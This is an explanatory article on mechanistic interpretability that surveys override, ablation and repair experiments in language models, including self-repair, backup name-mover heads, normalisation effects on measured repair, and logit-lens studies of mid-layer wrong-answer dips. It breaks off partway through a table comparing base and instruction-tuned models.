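# Override and repair experiments in language models: whether later layers can correct earlier errors

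## What it means for a later layer to correct an earlier error

In override and repair experiments, a researcher changes a large language model's internal state partway through its computation and records what the remaining layers do with it. An override experiment replaces or rescales part of the state to see whether later layers restore the original result. A repair experiment starts with a run that gives a wrong answer and inserts a state that the researcher thinks carries better information. These are working definitions, because studies use different names and sometimes have two names for one operation. Most of the models studied have 70 billion parameters or fewer and are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and examine and change their internal states.

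A language model computes each next word in dozens of successive layers, and halfway through, its state may favour the wrong word. If the output is still right, the later layers changed which word the model favoured. Whether that counts as correcting the error depends on what those layers would have added had there been no error.

### The forward pass

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and passes these vectors up through its layers. One trip from the prompt to a prediction is a forward pass. Every layer computes a new vector, its contribution, and adds it to the vector that came in:

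xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream x, the running vector at one token position, as the sum of the original token vector and the contribution cᵢ of each layer i so far. Layers can only add to this sum, so a later layer can remove an earlier error only by adding a vector that cancels it. Larger contributions can also outweigh the error, which reduces its influence but leaves it in the sum.

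A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. In the prompt "The capital city of France is", information about "France" can reach the last position, where the model has to produce "Paris", only through attention. The MLP then works on each position separately.

After the last layer, normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size (in the common variant, RMSNorm, the root mean square of its entries) and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final function converts the logits into probabilities. If the right answer, "Paris", has a logit of 14 and a wrong answer, "Rome", has a logit of 12, the margin of the right answer over the wrong one is +2.

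*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recommends measuring the logit difference between two answers rather than a single logit or probability, because a component that raises both answers equally does not affect the difference. For example, a component that favours city names in general would look helpful if we measured only the logit of "Paris", but it would add nothing to the margin between "Paris" and another city.

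Since the stream is a sum, the margin is nearly a sum too. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes the normalisation as a scale factor and so splits the logits into one term per layer. For the margin this gives

margin = (x₀·w + c₀·w + c₁·w + …) / σ

where x₀ is the original token vector, w is the direction that separates the two answers and σ is the size by which the normalisation divides. The terms add up only as long as σ stays constant, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out. With σ fixed, one can cut the stack at any layer and write the output margin as the margin in the middle plus whatever the later layers add.

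### Ways of altering and reading the state

Ablation replaces a component's output and then lets the rest of the model run. A researcher might set the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) to zero and measure how far the logit of "Paris" falls. But zero is an arbitrary value and may put the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, in which case the fall reflects the unusual state rather than the loss of the head. Many researchers therefore use the head's average output instead, or resample, which means using its output on another real prompt. Even an average can be unnatural. Rai and colleagues give the example of outputs that lie on a circle, whose average is at the centre, where there are no real outputs.

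In activation patching, the replacement comes from a second run that the researcher chooses. Rai and colleagues describe three runs: a clean run on a prompt about the capital of France, a run on the same prompt with Italy in place of France, and a patch run that combines them. Copying one component's state from the Italy run into the France run tests whether the model needs that component to output "Paris". Copying it from the France run into the Italy run tests whether that component alone is enough to restore "Paris".

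Repair experiments use the same operation with a different source for the inserted state. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) applied it to questions that take two steps of factual reasoning, where a model could do each step alone but failed to combine them. They also note that the layers after the patch can add information, so a right answer does not show that the inserted state contained all the information needed for it. This limit applies to every repair.

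Two other tools read the state without changing it. The logit lens takes the vector after, say, layer 20 of 32 and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding, which gives the logits the model would produce if it stopped there. If "Rome" scores above "Paris", the mid-network margin is negative. The tuned lens first passes the vector through a learned correction, because middle layers may encode their contents differently from the last one. The difference can be large. Rai and colleagues report that in the language model BLOOM, the logit lens returns the input token itself as the top prediction in more than half of the earlier layers.

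Even when an intermediate layer's state is translated correctly, it can contain little information about the answer. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) followed short factual questions through four models and found only a weak trace of the answer in the first half to two thirds of the layers. A margin of -1 in those layers may therefore reflect almost no information, in which case a later change of sign would show the model first forming an answer rather than correcting a mistake.

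Researchers also distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the answer's logit without passing through later layers. *Successor Heads* (2023) explains how to measure it for an attention head. One lets the later layers run on the intact state, then subtracts the head's output at the end of the model and adds the ablated output in its place. To measure the total effect, one replaces the output at the head itself and recomputes everything after it.

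A head's direct effect on a logit can differ from the effect of ablating the head. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because something downstream supplies the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this amount self-repair and define it as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, here -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.

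### Four meanings of correction

The literature uses "correction" and its near-synonyms for at least four phenomena, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for another.

In self-repair, later layers make up for a removed part of the model. McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model and saw a later attention layer's direct effect grow. In such a test, the experimenter creates the deficit, and the original run need not have contained any mistake. If later layers restore the original output, they do so even if it was wrong.

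Correcting an earlier error can mean opposing what the previous layer wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of all pairs of layers over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, without ablating anything. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and -1 for opposite ones. Neighbouring layers averaged about -0.2 in five of seven model families, while layers further apart were mostly unrelated or mildly aligned. The effect is missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. It may be somewhat weaker than -0.2, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, ran the released protocol on the first paper's main model and got an average of -0.123 over the range of layers where the effect was reported, with the strongest pairs near -0.21.

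Patrawala and colleagues then rescaled one layer's contribution before it reached the next layer. The next layer opposed the contribution more when it was doubled and less when it was weakened, and the relation was close to linear. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added a vector in the missing direction. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they say they did not test this. Their measurement does not distinguish correct contributions from errors. It compares whole vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the direction separating "Paris" from "Rome" is only one of thousands, so a layer can strongly oppose the previous one without changing the margin between those answers.

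**Reversing a wrong preference before the output.** Here the error is the model's own preference for a wrong answer. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) reports that in aligned models the wrong answer leads for a phase in the middle layers, and that late layers then "rescue" the decision. The paper raises this as a problem for safety testing, because a test that looks only at outputs would pass a model whose right answers depend on a late reversal, and compressing the model might then be enough to make those answers wrong.

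*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) counts the same kind of event differently. It studies models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. It records a "fix" when a token's prediction is wrong at one layer and right at the next, and a "break" for the reverse. In the later layers, fixes increase more than breaks. Breaks need to be counted too, because layers that changed predictions at random would also produce many fixes.

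**Answering correctly from a damaged prompt.** If a user types "The captial of Frnace is" and the model still answers "Paris", a later layer has not necessarily corrected an earlier error. The damage is in the input and every layer works as usual. The middle of the network may never have held a wrong answer, because attention may have gathered enough from the intact words at an early stage. The "corrupt run" of activation patching looks similar but is usually a different case. If researchers replace France with Italy, "Rome" is the right answer to the new prompt, so a model that gives it has not failed to recover. A closer case is the variant in which researchers add random noise to the vectors of the original prompt, but they then restore the answer themselves by copying in clean states.

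### Outvoting and active response

In all four phenomena, later layers may be responding to the error by changing what they add, or they may be outweighing it with what they would have added anyway.

In a hypothetical unmodified run, the mid-network margin is -1, the later layers add +3, and the output margin is +2. The +3 could be a fixed amount or partly a reaction to the -1, and this run isn't enough to determine which. To find out, a researcher pushes the mid-network margin further in the wrong direction, to -2, and lets the later layers recompute. If they still add +3, the output margin is +1 and they have corrected none of the change. If they add +4, the output margin is back at +2 and they have fully compensated for it.

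The compensation fraction puts this on a scale:

compensation fraction = - (change in the later contribution) / (change in the earlier margin)

| Run | Middle margin | Later layers add | Output margin | Compensation fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | -1 | +3 | +2 | |
| Pushed, later layers unchanged | -2 | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Pushed, half made up | -2 | +3.5 | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| Pushed, fully made up | -2 | +4 | +2 | 1 |
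| Pushed, damage spreads | -2 | +2 | 0 | -1 |

In the row with a fraction of 0, the output margin is still positive, so the model gives the right answer after the push. Measuring only accuracy would wrongly count this as a recovery. Self-repair can be measured on the same scale by using the logit instead of the margin. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the logit would fall by 0.5, but later computation restores 0.3, a fraction of 0.6. The fraction is unstable when the push hardly moves the middle margin, because the denominator is then close to zero. Averaging the two changes over many prompts before dividing is therefore safer than averaging the ratios.

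Dam and Gopalakrishnan come closest to making this separation on real models. They took the vector that one layer writes into the stream and ran the next layer's MLP with and without that vector in its input. The MLP's output along the vector when the vector is absent from the input corresponds to outvoting, or to plain support if the two agree. The drop in that output when the vector is present, which they call damping, is active response. Damping per unit of the earlier vector is a compensation fraction for one MLP, measured along the vector instead of along the margin. The next layer's attention may also respond, but they did not split its share.

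In OLMo-1B, a small model with public training checkpoints, the part written anyway stayed between 0.12 and 0.18 from early training to the end, while the damping grew from 0.004 to 0.304, so this model acquired the active response during training. However, the response is not specific to errors. In all ten models with gated MLPs, a now common design in which a gate scales each neuron's output, the next layer damped the previous layer's vector less than it damped the vector that the previous layer had written at a different token.

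Dam and Gopalakrishnan trace this opposition to the usual gate functions, which dip slightly below zero. A closed gate therefore still lets through a small negative multiple of its input, and over thousands of neurons this shrinks the MLP's input on average. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while phasing out the negative dip, the average cosine between neighbouring layers rose from -0.184 to +0.021. The same training with the gate unchanged ended at -0.170. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that opposition shows which features a model rejects.

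A high compensation fraction shows that a later layer responds to a change in an earlier one, but not what the response is for. In a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, an early component normally outputs u, a later component adds something to it, and the researcher sets the early component's output to zero. The later component can be a backup or an eraser. A backup normally adds nothing, but supplies u when the early output is missing. An eraser always adds the negative of whatever the early component wrote, so the total is zero before and after the ablation. The compensation fraction is 1 in both versions, but only the backup preserves an answer. The eraser would cancel a correct signal as readily as a wrong one. Researchers need controls to tell such cases apart, including pushes of equal size towards the right answer and tests of how much the layer matters on inputs without errors.

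Final normalisation also complicates the sum. The logit lens normally divides the middle state by its own size, whereas the output uses the size of the final state, so the difference between the two margins is not exactly what the later layers added. The intervention can also change the final size. In the pushed run where the later layers still add +3, suppose the push makes the final vector 10 percent smaller. Dividing by 0.9 makes every term larger in magnitude, so the middle margin becomes -2.22, the later layers appear to add +3.33, and the fraction comes out at about 0.27, although no layer has changed its contribution.

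Ablation often shrinks the final vector in this way. Rushing and Nanda found that resampling the output of one head in the small model Pythia-160M reduced the scale factor on about 91 percent of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Rescaling affects a single logit more than a margin because it multiplies the existing value. A 2 percent increase adds 0.3 to a logit of 15 but only 0.04 to a margin of 2. The remedy is to use the untouched run's scale factor for both runs and to report the rescaling separately.

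## Removing a component and measuring what later layers add

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Researchers first came across self-repair in 2022, while checking a finished analysis for gaps. That analysis, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model's margin in favor of the right name is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time.

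Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, sit near the end of the network, attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy that name into the output. The circuit contained several heads of most kinds, so the researchers removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had overlooked any others. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name belongs here but erases which name it is. Removing the three heads reduced the margin by only 5 percent.

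They then searched the damaged model for heads with a direct effect on the margin, as they had in the intact one, and found heads that had contributed little before. They kept the eight that belonged to no other group and changed the margin by more than 2 percent, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Only four of the eight behaved like the originals. Two copied both names equally, and the other two attended mainly to "John".

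Some of the recovery came from reduced opposition rather than added support. In the intact model, two other heads write against the name they attend to, which lowers the margin. After the removal, one lowered it less and the other raised it.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the effect. Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step, which would favor models with backup components. They left open whether the effect occurred outside this one task.

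### Whole layers in a larger model

A year later McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed whole attention or MLP layers instead of heads. They replaced the removed layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

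For most of the 32 layers, the total effect of ablating the layer on the logit of the model's top-ranked token was smaller than the layer's direct effect on that logit. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation also removes input that later layers may need.

To find out why, they ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, the direct effect of attention layer 20 rose substantially, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the logit of the leading token in this model, pushed it down less after the ablation.

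McGrath and colleagues then added up all the later changes for each ablation and compared the sum with the direct effect of the missing layer. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, with later layers restoring about 70 percent of the lost logit. The relation was most regular at layer 23, where compensation explained 92 percent of the variance in how later layers changed. The 92 percent measures how regular the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored. It would be 100 percent even if later layers always made up exactly one tenth of the loss.

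The kind of compensation also changed with depth. After ablations in earlier layers, changes in attention accounted for the larger share of the response, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLPs that suppressed the leading token less. So hardly any of the response at this depth, where it was most predictable, came from another layer replacing the removed layer's contribution.

### Single heads on ordinary text

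Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed one attention head at a time, replacing its output with what it produced on unrelated text. They ran the models on The Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. They tested the Pythia models from 160 million to 1 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Llama-7B, using a million tokens for most of them.

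Such an output has almost no direct effect on the right token, so the head's direct effect falls by roughly its whole original value. This simplifies their measure:

self-repair ≈ change in logit + original direct effect

If a head adds 2.0 to the right token's logit and removing it costs only 0.8, self-repair is −0.8 + 2.0 = 1.2.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore averaged each head's self-repair over the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest, because measurements on other tokens would have been mostly noise. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, and removing a head usually still made the model's prediction worse.

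The amount of self-repair varies widely between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for heads in Pythia-410M that looked self-repaired on average, and found that the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed. When the repair exceeded the head's contribution, removing the head raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. For some heads, there was no clear relation between the head's direct effect and how much the logit changed when it was removed. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as a fixed 70 percent repair for late heads, describes the data.

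A backup that replaces a lost contribution should not exceed it, so this overcorrection suggests that at least some of the measured repair comes from something else.

### How normalisation imitates repair

Rushing and Nanda found one such source where no later layer could have contributed. In the Pythia models, a layer's attention and MLP work on the same input, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. They still found self-repair for these heads.

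As an invented example, suppose the contributions to the correct token's logit add up to 20 and the normalisation divides by 10, which gives a logit of 2.0. One head supplies 2 of the 20, so its direct effect is 2/10 = 0.2. Without the head, the sum is 18, and at the old scale the logit would be 1.8. But removing the head also shortens the final vector, and if the scale falls to 9, the logit is still 18/9 = 2.0. Measured self-repair is the change in the logit plus the head's direct effect, or 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. This equals the head's entire direct effect, even though no later layer changed what it added.

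For a head with only the normalisation after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it. In the example the two terms are +0.22 and −0.22. A small drop in scale is enough to matter because the first term multiplies the whole logit, which is usually much larger than any one head's share. With a larger drop, the logit rises above its original value, so normalisation alone can produce overcorrection.

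The margin is less affected. If a wrong token had a logit of 1.0, with no contribution from this head, self-repair measured on the margin would be 0.09 instead of 0.2.

The scale falls because a head that supports the right token tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream, so subtracting it shortens the sum. Rushing and Nanda point out that choosing the tokens where the head's direct effect is largest exaggerates this. How often the scale falls also depends on the kind of ablation. For the Pythia-160M head, the scale factor fell on about 91 percent of such tokens under resampling, about 99 percent when they replaced the head's output with its average, and all of them when they replaced it with zero.

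Rushing and Nanda's estimate of the overall share, about 30 percent, is rough. For each token they divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect, capped the result between 0 and 100 percent, and then averaged across tokens. Without the caps, a few tokens with tiny direct effects produced meaningless extremes. But the caps can also create a positive average out of noise. For example, values of +100 and −100 percent average to zero, but after capping they average to 50 percent. The paper also describes the figure in one place as a share of the direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair, which are different quantities. If later computation restores 60 percent of a head's direct effect, 30 percent of the direct effect is half of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a measurement of its size.

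### Neurons that stop subtracting

Much of the remaining repair came from MLPs, where Rushing and Nanda looked at single neurons. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If a researcher deletes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. This counts as 0.7 of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It is the effect seen in the earlier studies, where later components stopped opposing a component once it was removed, but in single neurons.

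In Pythia-160M, researchers removed a head just before the last MLP layer and identified, for each token, the neuron that compensated most for the loss. That neuron usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one after it, even though the MLP layer as a whole supported the right token. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, on more than 40 percent of the tokens tested, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect.

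The neurons that contributed most to the repair varied from token to token. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16 percent of the tokens with the most repair. Roughly 40 percent of the layer's neurons also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so the sparse group accounts for only part of the layer's response. If most compensation were of this kind, self-repair would be a by-product of opposition that was already there, like the opposition Patrawala and colleagues measured between neighbouring layers.

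Rushing and Nanda also offer an explanation that fits error correction better. Their iterative inference hypothesis is that many layers each bring the current prediction a little closer to the next token, and that heads in several successive layers can do the same job. The earliest of these heads does it and writes a signal that suppresses the later ones. When a researcher removes the early head, this signal is missing and a later head does the job.

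Some of Rushing and Nanda's results fit this explanation. On general text, GPT-2 Small's backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the state that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names in the original task as well. When they added the output of one GPT-2 Medium head to its own input, the head contributed less, in proportion to the amount added. But they had the impression that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, are not self-repaired at all.

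If the strong form of the hypothesis were right, later layers would reduce any gap between the current prediction and the right token, whether an ablation or a mistake caused it. None of these tests started from a wrong prediction, and their results support only the narrower claim that several heads can do similar work and that the output of one head can suppress another.

### Finding the components that compensate

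A backup that contributes nothing in the intact model is hard to tell from a component that never contributes anything. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove this with a small construction. Let a model write the answer with strength

q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 while the primary component works and 0 once it is gone, and b is 1 for an intact backup and 0 for a deleted one. With q = 1 the strength is 1 whatever b is, so neither deleting the backup nor computing the gradient with respect to it reveals anything. With q = 0 the strength is b, and deleting the backup removes the answer.

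Their method therefore ablates every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after the primary components are gone, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows:

score = size of effect with primaries removed − size of effect in the intact model

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's original probabilities and averaged over prompts. This measure doesn't require correct answers, but the researcher must already know which components are primary. The subtraction matters for studying error correction because a head with an equally large effect in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

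Gong and colleagues tested the method on the three name movers of GPT-2 Small. When they set the heads' outputs to zero on their own sample of sentences, the margin fell by 11 percent, compared with 5 percent in the original study. They also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
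| Eight documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Output margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The margin also includes the contributions of the MLPs and the original token vectors, so the columns do not add up to it exactly. The documented backups gained 1.11. The other 133 heads together gained 1.16, and about two thirds of that gain brought their combined contribution from −0.77 up to zero. The documented backups account for only about half of what the attention heads made up.

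The conditional ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94 percent of the time. The best standard attribution method run on the intact model managed 67 percent, and a version of the score without the subtraction managed 76 percent. Two other measures taken on the intact model did about as well as the conditional ranking. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers gave 93 percent, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 96 percent. Both measure how much a head resembles the name movers rather than how it responds to their removal. The conditional ranking was less exact at the very top, where its first eight heads included four of the eight documented backups. The other four are not necessarily mistakes, because the original list was incomplete.

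Two controls strengthen this result. First, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the margin and in how far they shifted the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the success rate fell to about 40 percent, below chance, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. Second, they held the normalisation at its original scale during the ablations, and the success rate rose to 98 percent. The documented backups kept about 81 percent of their growth, while the growth of other heads fell below zero on average, so normalisation cannot explain these backups.

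To test whether the heads' responses support the answer, which a growing effect alone does not show, the researchers removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their intact outputs so that they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90. In the same test, it fell by 0.57 for the documented backups and by 0.27 for a random set of eight heads, with wide variation between samples.

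They also weakened the name movers in steps instead of deleting them. At reductions of 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, the size of the backups' outputs rose by about 4, 8, 11 and 15 percent. This steady rise looks more like a response in proportion to what the name movers write than like a spare switching on when a signal is missing, which would produce a jump.

Evidence beyond this one circuit is weaker. In a held-out test, Gong and colleagues took 12 cases from four kinds of attention head, removed the primary heads, and then held each remaining head at its intact output to measure how much repair it carried. They used one set of prompts to score how much each head's effect grew after the removal, and another to measure repair. The two rankings were positively correlated in 11 of 12 cases, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.12 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.20), so growth in a head's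 effect only weakly predicts whether it carries repair.

They also tried the method on eight models from six other families, using induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. In all eight, the heads it selected completed the known circuit better than a random set of the same size. That is an easy comparison, because most heads have nothing to do with repeated sequences. The selected heads did better than the next-strongest induction heads in five of the eight models.

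### Why an ablation is an artificial fault

An ablation can put a model into a state that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair serves a purpose, but the effect of normalisation made them doubt it. They suspect that other cases of self-repair are also side effects. McGrath and colleagues asked why a model would have any protection against a fault that never occurs in use. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks a component, which would make robustness useful during training, but they did not test this in their experiments.

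Compensation also does not inherently favor right answers. Suppose a head lowers the right token's logit by 1.0, and removing it raises that logit by only 0.4. Self-repair is then 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, so later computation has restored 0.6 of the 1.0 reduction. Rushing and Nanda expect negative values for heads with a negative direct effect. The late MLPs in Chinchilla likewise push down the leading token. McGrath and colleagues measured this on prompts that the model could answer correctly, though the same effect would look like correction if a wrong token were leading.

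The largest difference is that deleting a component removes information from the stream, whereas an error adds misleading information to it. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, "Mary" was still in the prompt and earlier heads still marked "John" as the repeated name, so the backups had the information they needed. In another experiment on the same circuit, they kept every name mover and backup but changed the input to these heads. Four heads in the middle of the network normally steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these four heads with those from a sentence in which "Mary" was the repeated name. The margin went from +3.55 to −3.16, so the model now scored "John" higher than "Mary" by almost as much as it had scored "Mary" higher before.

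## When the middle layers favour the wrong answer and the output is right

To find out whether later layers correct errors that arise without an ablation, a researcher has to find inputs where a middle layer of the intact model favours the wrong answer, then test whether the later layers make the output right. The fullest attempt so far is *Wrong Before Right*, a July 2026 preprint by Jiaqi Deng, an independent researcher. It covers 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

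### Measuring the dip with paired prompts

Deng wrote 278 pairs of short contexts. The two contexts in a pair share the same two candidate answers and differ only in an element that reverses the meaning. An invented example is "The museum permits photos. Taking photos is" and "The museum does not permit photos. Taking photos is", with the candidate answers "allowed" and "forbidden". Of the pairs, 200 are what Deng calls value flips, 48 are explicit negations and 30 concern permission.

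At each layer Deng used the logit lens to compute the margin of one candidate over the other in both contexts, and then subtracted:

difference = margin in context A − margin in context B

The subtraction removes preferences that have nothing to do with the context. If "allowed" is the more common word and the lens favours it everywhere, both margins contain the same bonus and it cancels. An invented trajectory for the museum pair might look like this:

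| Depth | Margin of "allowed" after "permits" | Margin of "allowed" after "does not permit" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| 40% | +0.4 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | +1.5 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| 100% | +3.0 | −2.0 | +5.0 |

The wrong-dip is the largest magnitude the difference reaches with the sign opposite to its final one, measured between 25 and 90 percent of the model's depth. Here it is 0.6. The commit layer is the last depth at which the difference has a different sign from the output, here 60 percent.

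A dip means that adding "not" has temporarily moved the margin in the wrong direction, which is not quite the same as the middle layers favouring the wrong answer. At 60 percent depth, the model in this example favours "allowed" after both "permits", which is right, and "does not permit", which is wrong. But it already favoured "allowed" after "does not permit" at 20 percent, where there is no dip.

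The final difference is ambiguous in the same way. If the second context had ended at +1.0 instead of −2.0, the difference would be +2.0 and still have the right sign, although the model would be calling the photos allowed after reading that they are not. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison in six open-weight models. Negating a prompt moved the margin in the right direction for 95 to 98 percent of pairs, but the models answered only 45 to 58 percent of the negated prompts correctly.

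Deng treats the final difference as the model's decision and reports a pair accuracy of at least 97 percent for every model. Some of those pairs may therefore contain a wrong answer to one of the two contexts. In such a pair, the later layers reversed the direction of the model's response to "not" but left one output wrong.

### How a lens can create a dip

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens amounts to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. Models are not trained to run that way, and the resulting predictions can be badly skewed. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the final layer's by about 4 to 5 bits at most depths. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. Subtracting the lens results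 for paired contexts removes the part of this bias that is the same in both.

Subtraction doesn't help with representational drift, the tendency of models to encode the same feature differently at different depths. Suppose the middle layers mark the word "not" by adding a vector p, which later layers use to produce "forbidden". The vector p may happen to point slightly towards "allowed" along w, the direction that separates the two answers in the output matrix. The lens then adds p·w/σ to the margin of "allowed" in the negated context only, and the difference falls by the same amount. This looks like a dip, although the state contains the right information and no layer has favoured the wrong answer.

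A tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, should reduce this problem. The dip shrank when Deng trained one on prompts from the task, but came back when Deng trained one on general text. Deng concludes that the task-trained lens over-corrected by learning the phenomenon itself. That is possible, since a tuned lens learns to reproduce the final layer's predictions and can learn to turn any trace of "not" into the right answer, even if the model hasn't used that trace yet. But drift would produce the same pattern if general text contains too few contrasts of this kind for a lens to learn how the middle layers encode them. The choice of lens also matters outside this task. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), common words dominated the early-layer predictions under the tuned lens but were a minority under the logit lens.

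Both lenses only decode the state, so they can't show that later layers use the decoded information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes this limit for the logit lens. Deng's stronger check, in the style of Patchscopes, copies the mid-layer state into a run on a neutral prompt and has the model's remaining layers produce an answer. Because the answer now depends on how those layers process the state, a vector that merely decodes to "allowed" through the output matrix should no longer count as a preference for it.

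Llama-3-8B had a dip of 0.72 under the logit lens and 0.023 under the transplant. Scale could explain part of this gap, because a state may move the answer less in another prompt than in its own. But scale alone would shrink every model's dip by about the same factor. On one held-out set, the dip of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to about a quarter of its size under the lens (from 0.487 to 0.129), while that of Llama-3-8B fell to about a fifteenth (from 0.716 to 0.049). Most of Llama's apparent dip on these items therefore seems to come from the lens.

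In a transplant, as in any repair experiment, the layers after the insertion can supply the answer themselves. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a Llama 3 model that received no internal states produced results very similar to those of Patchscopes. Comparing two states in the same neutral prompt reduces this risk, because whatever the prompt adds to both cancels out.

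Moving the state cuts it off from the original prompt, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues intended. This is a more serious limit on the late-rescue reading, because in the original run the later layers can still attend to every word of the context. If the transplanted state leads to "allowed", it may favour the wrong answer, or it may lack information that the later layers would normally retrieve from the prompt. In the second case, the later layers in the original run would still be processing the question, with no error to correct.

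There is evidence that negation works partly like this. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of "not" through Gemma 3-12B, using questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". The effect first reached the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", mainly in layers 8 to 11, and then reached the last position in layers 22 to 25. Some later heads then reduced their attention to "Spain", which weakened retrieval of "Madrid". In one such head, attention to the words that identify the original answer fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent when the model handled the negation successfully, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when it wrongly repeated the original answer.

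If "not" reaches the last position late, that would explain why a middle layer favours the wrong answer in a negated context. It wouldn't explain a dip, because two contexts that look alike at the last position give a difference near zero, not a negative one. For a real dip, "not" has to temporarily raise the wrong answer's score. Zhou and colleagues mention an earlier observation of this kind, that "not X" can make X more accessible. Noise in the lens readings could also produce a wrong-dip, because the wrong-dip is the lowest point of the trajectory and a difference that wavers around zero in the middle layers will sometimes be negative.

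### Model size and family

To compare models, Deng used the transplant and measured how much the dip changes from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. A positive change means the tuned version has the larger dip.

| Model | Change in dip | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
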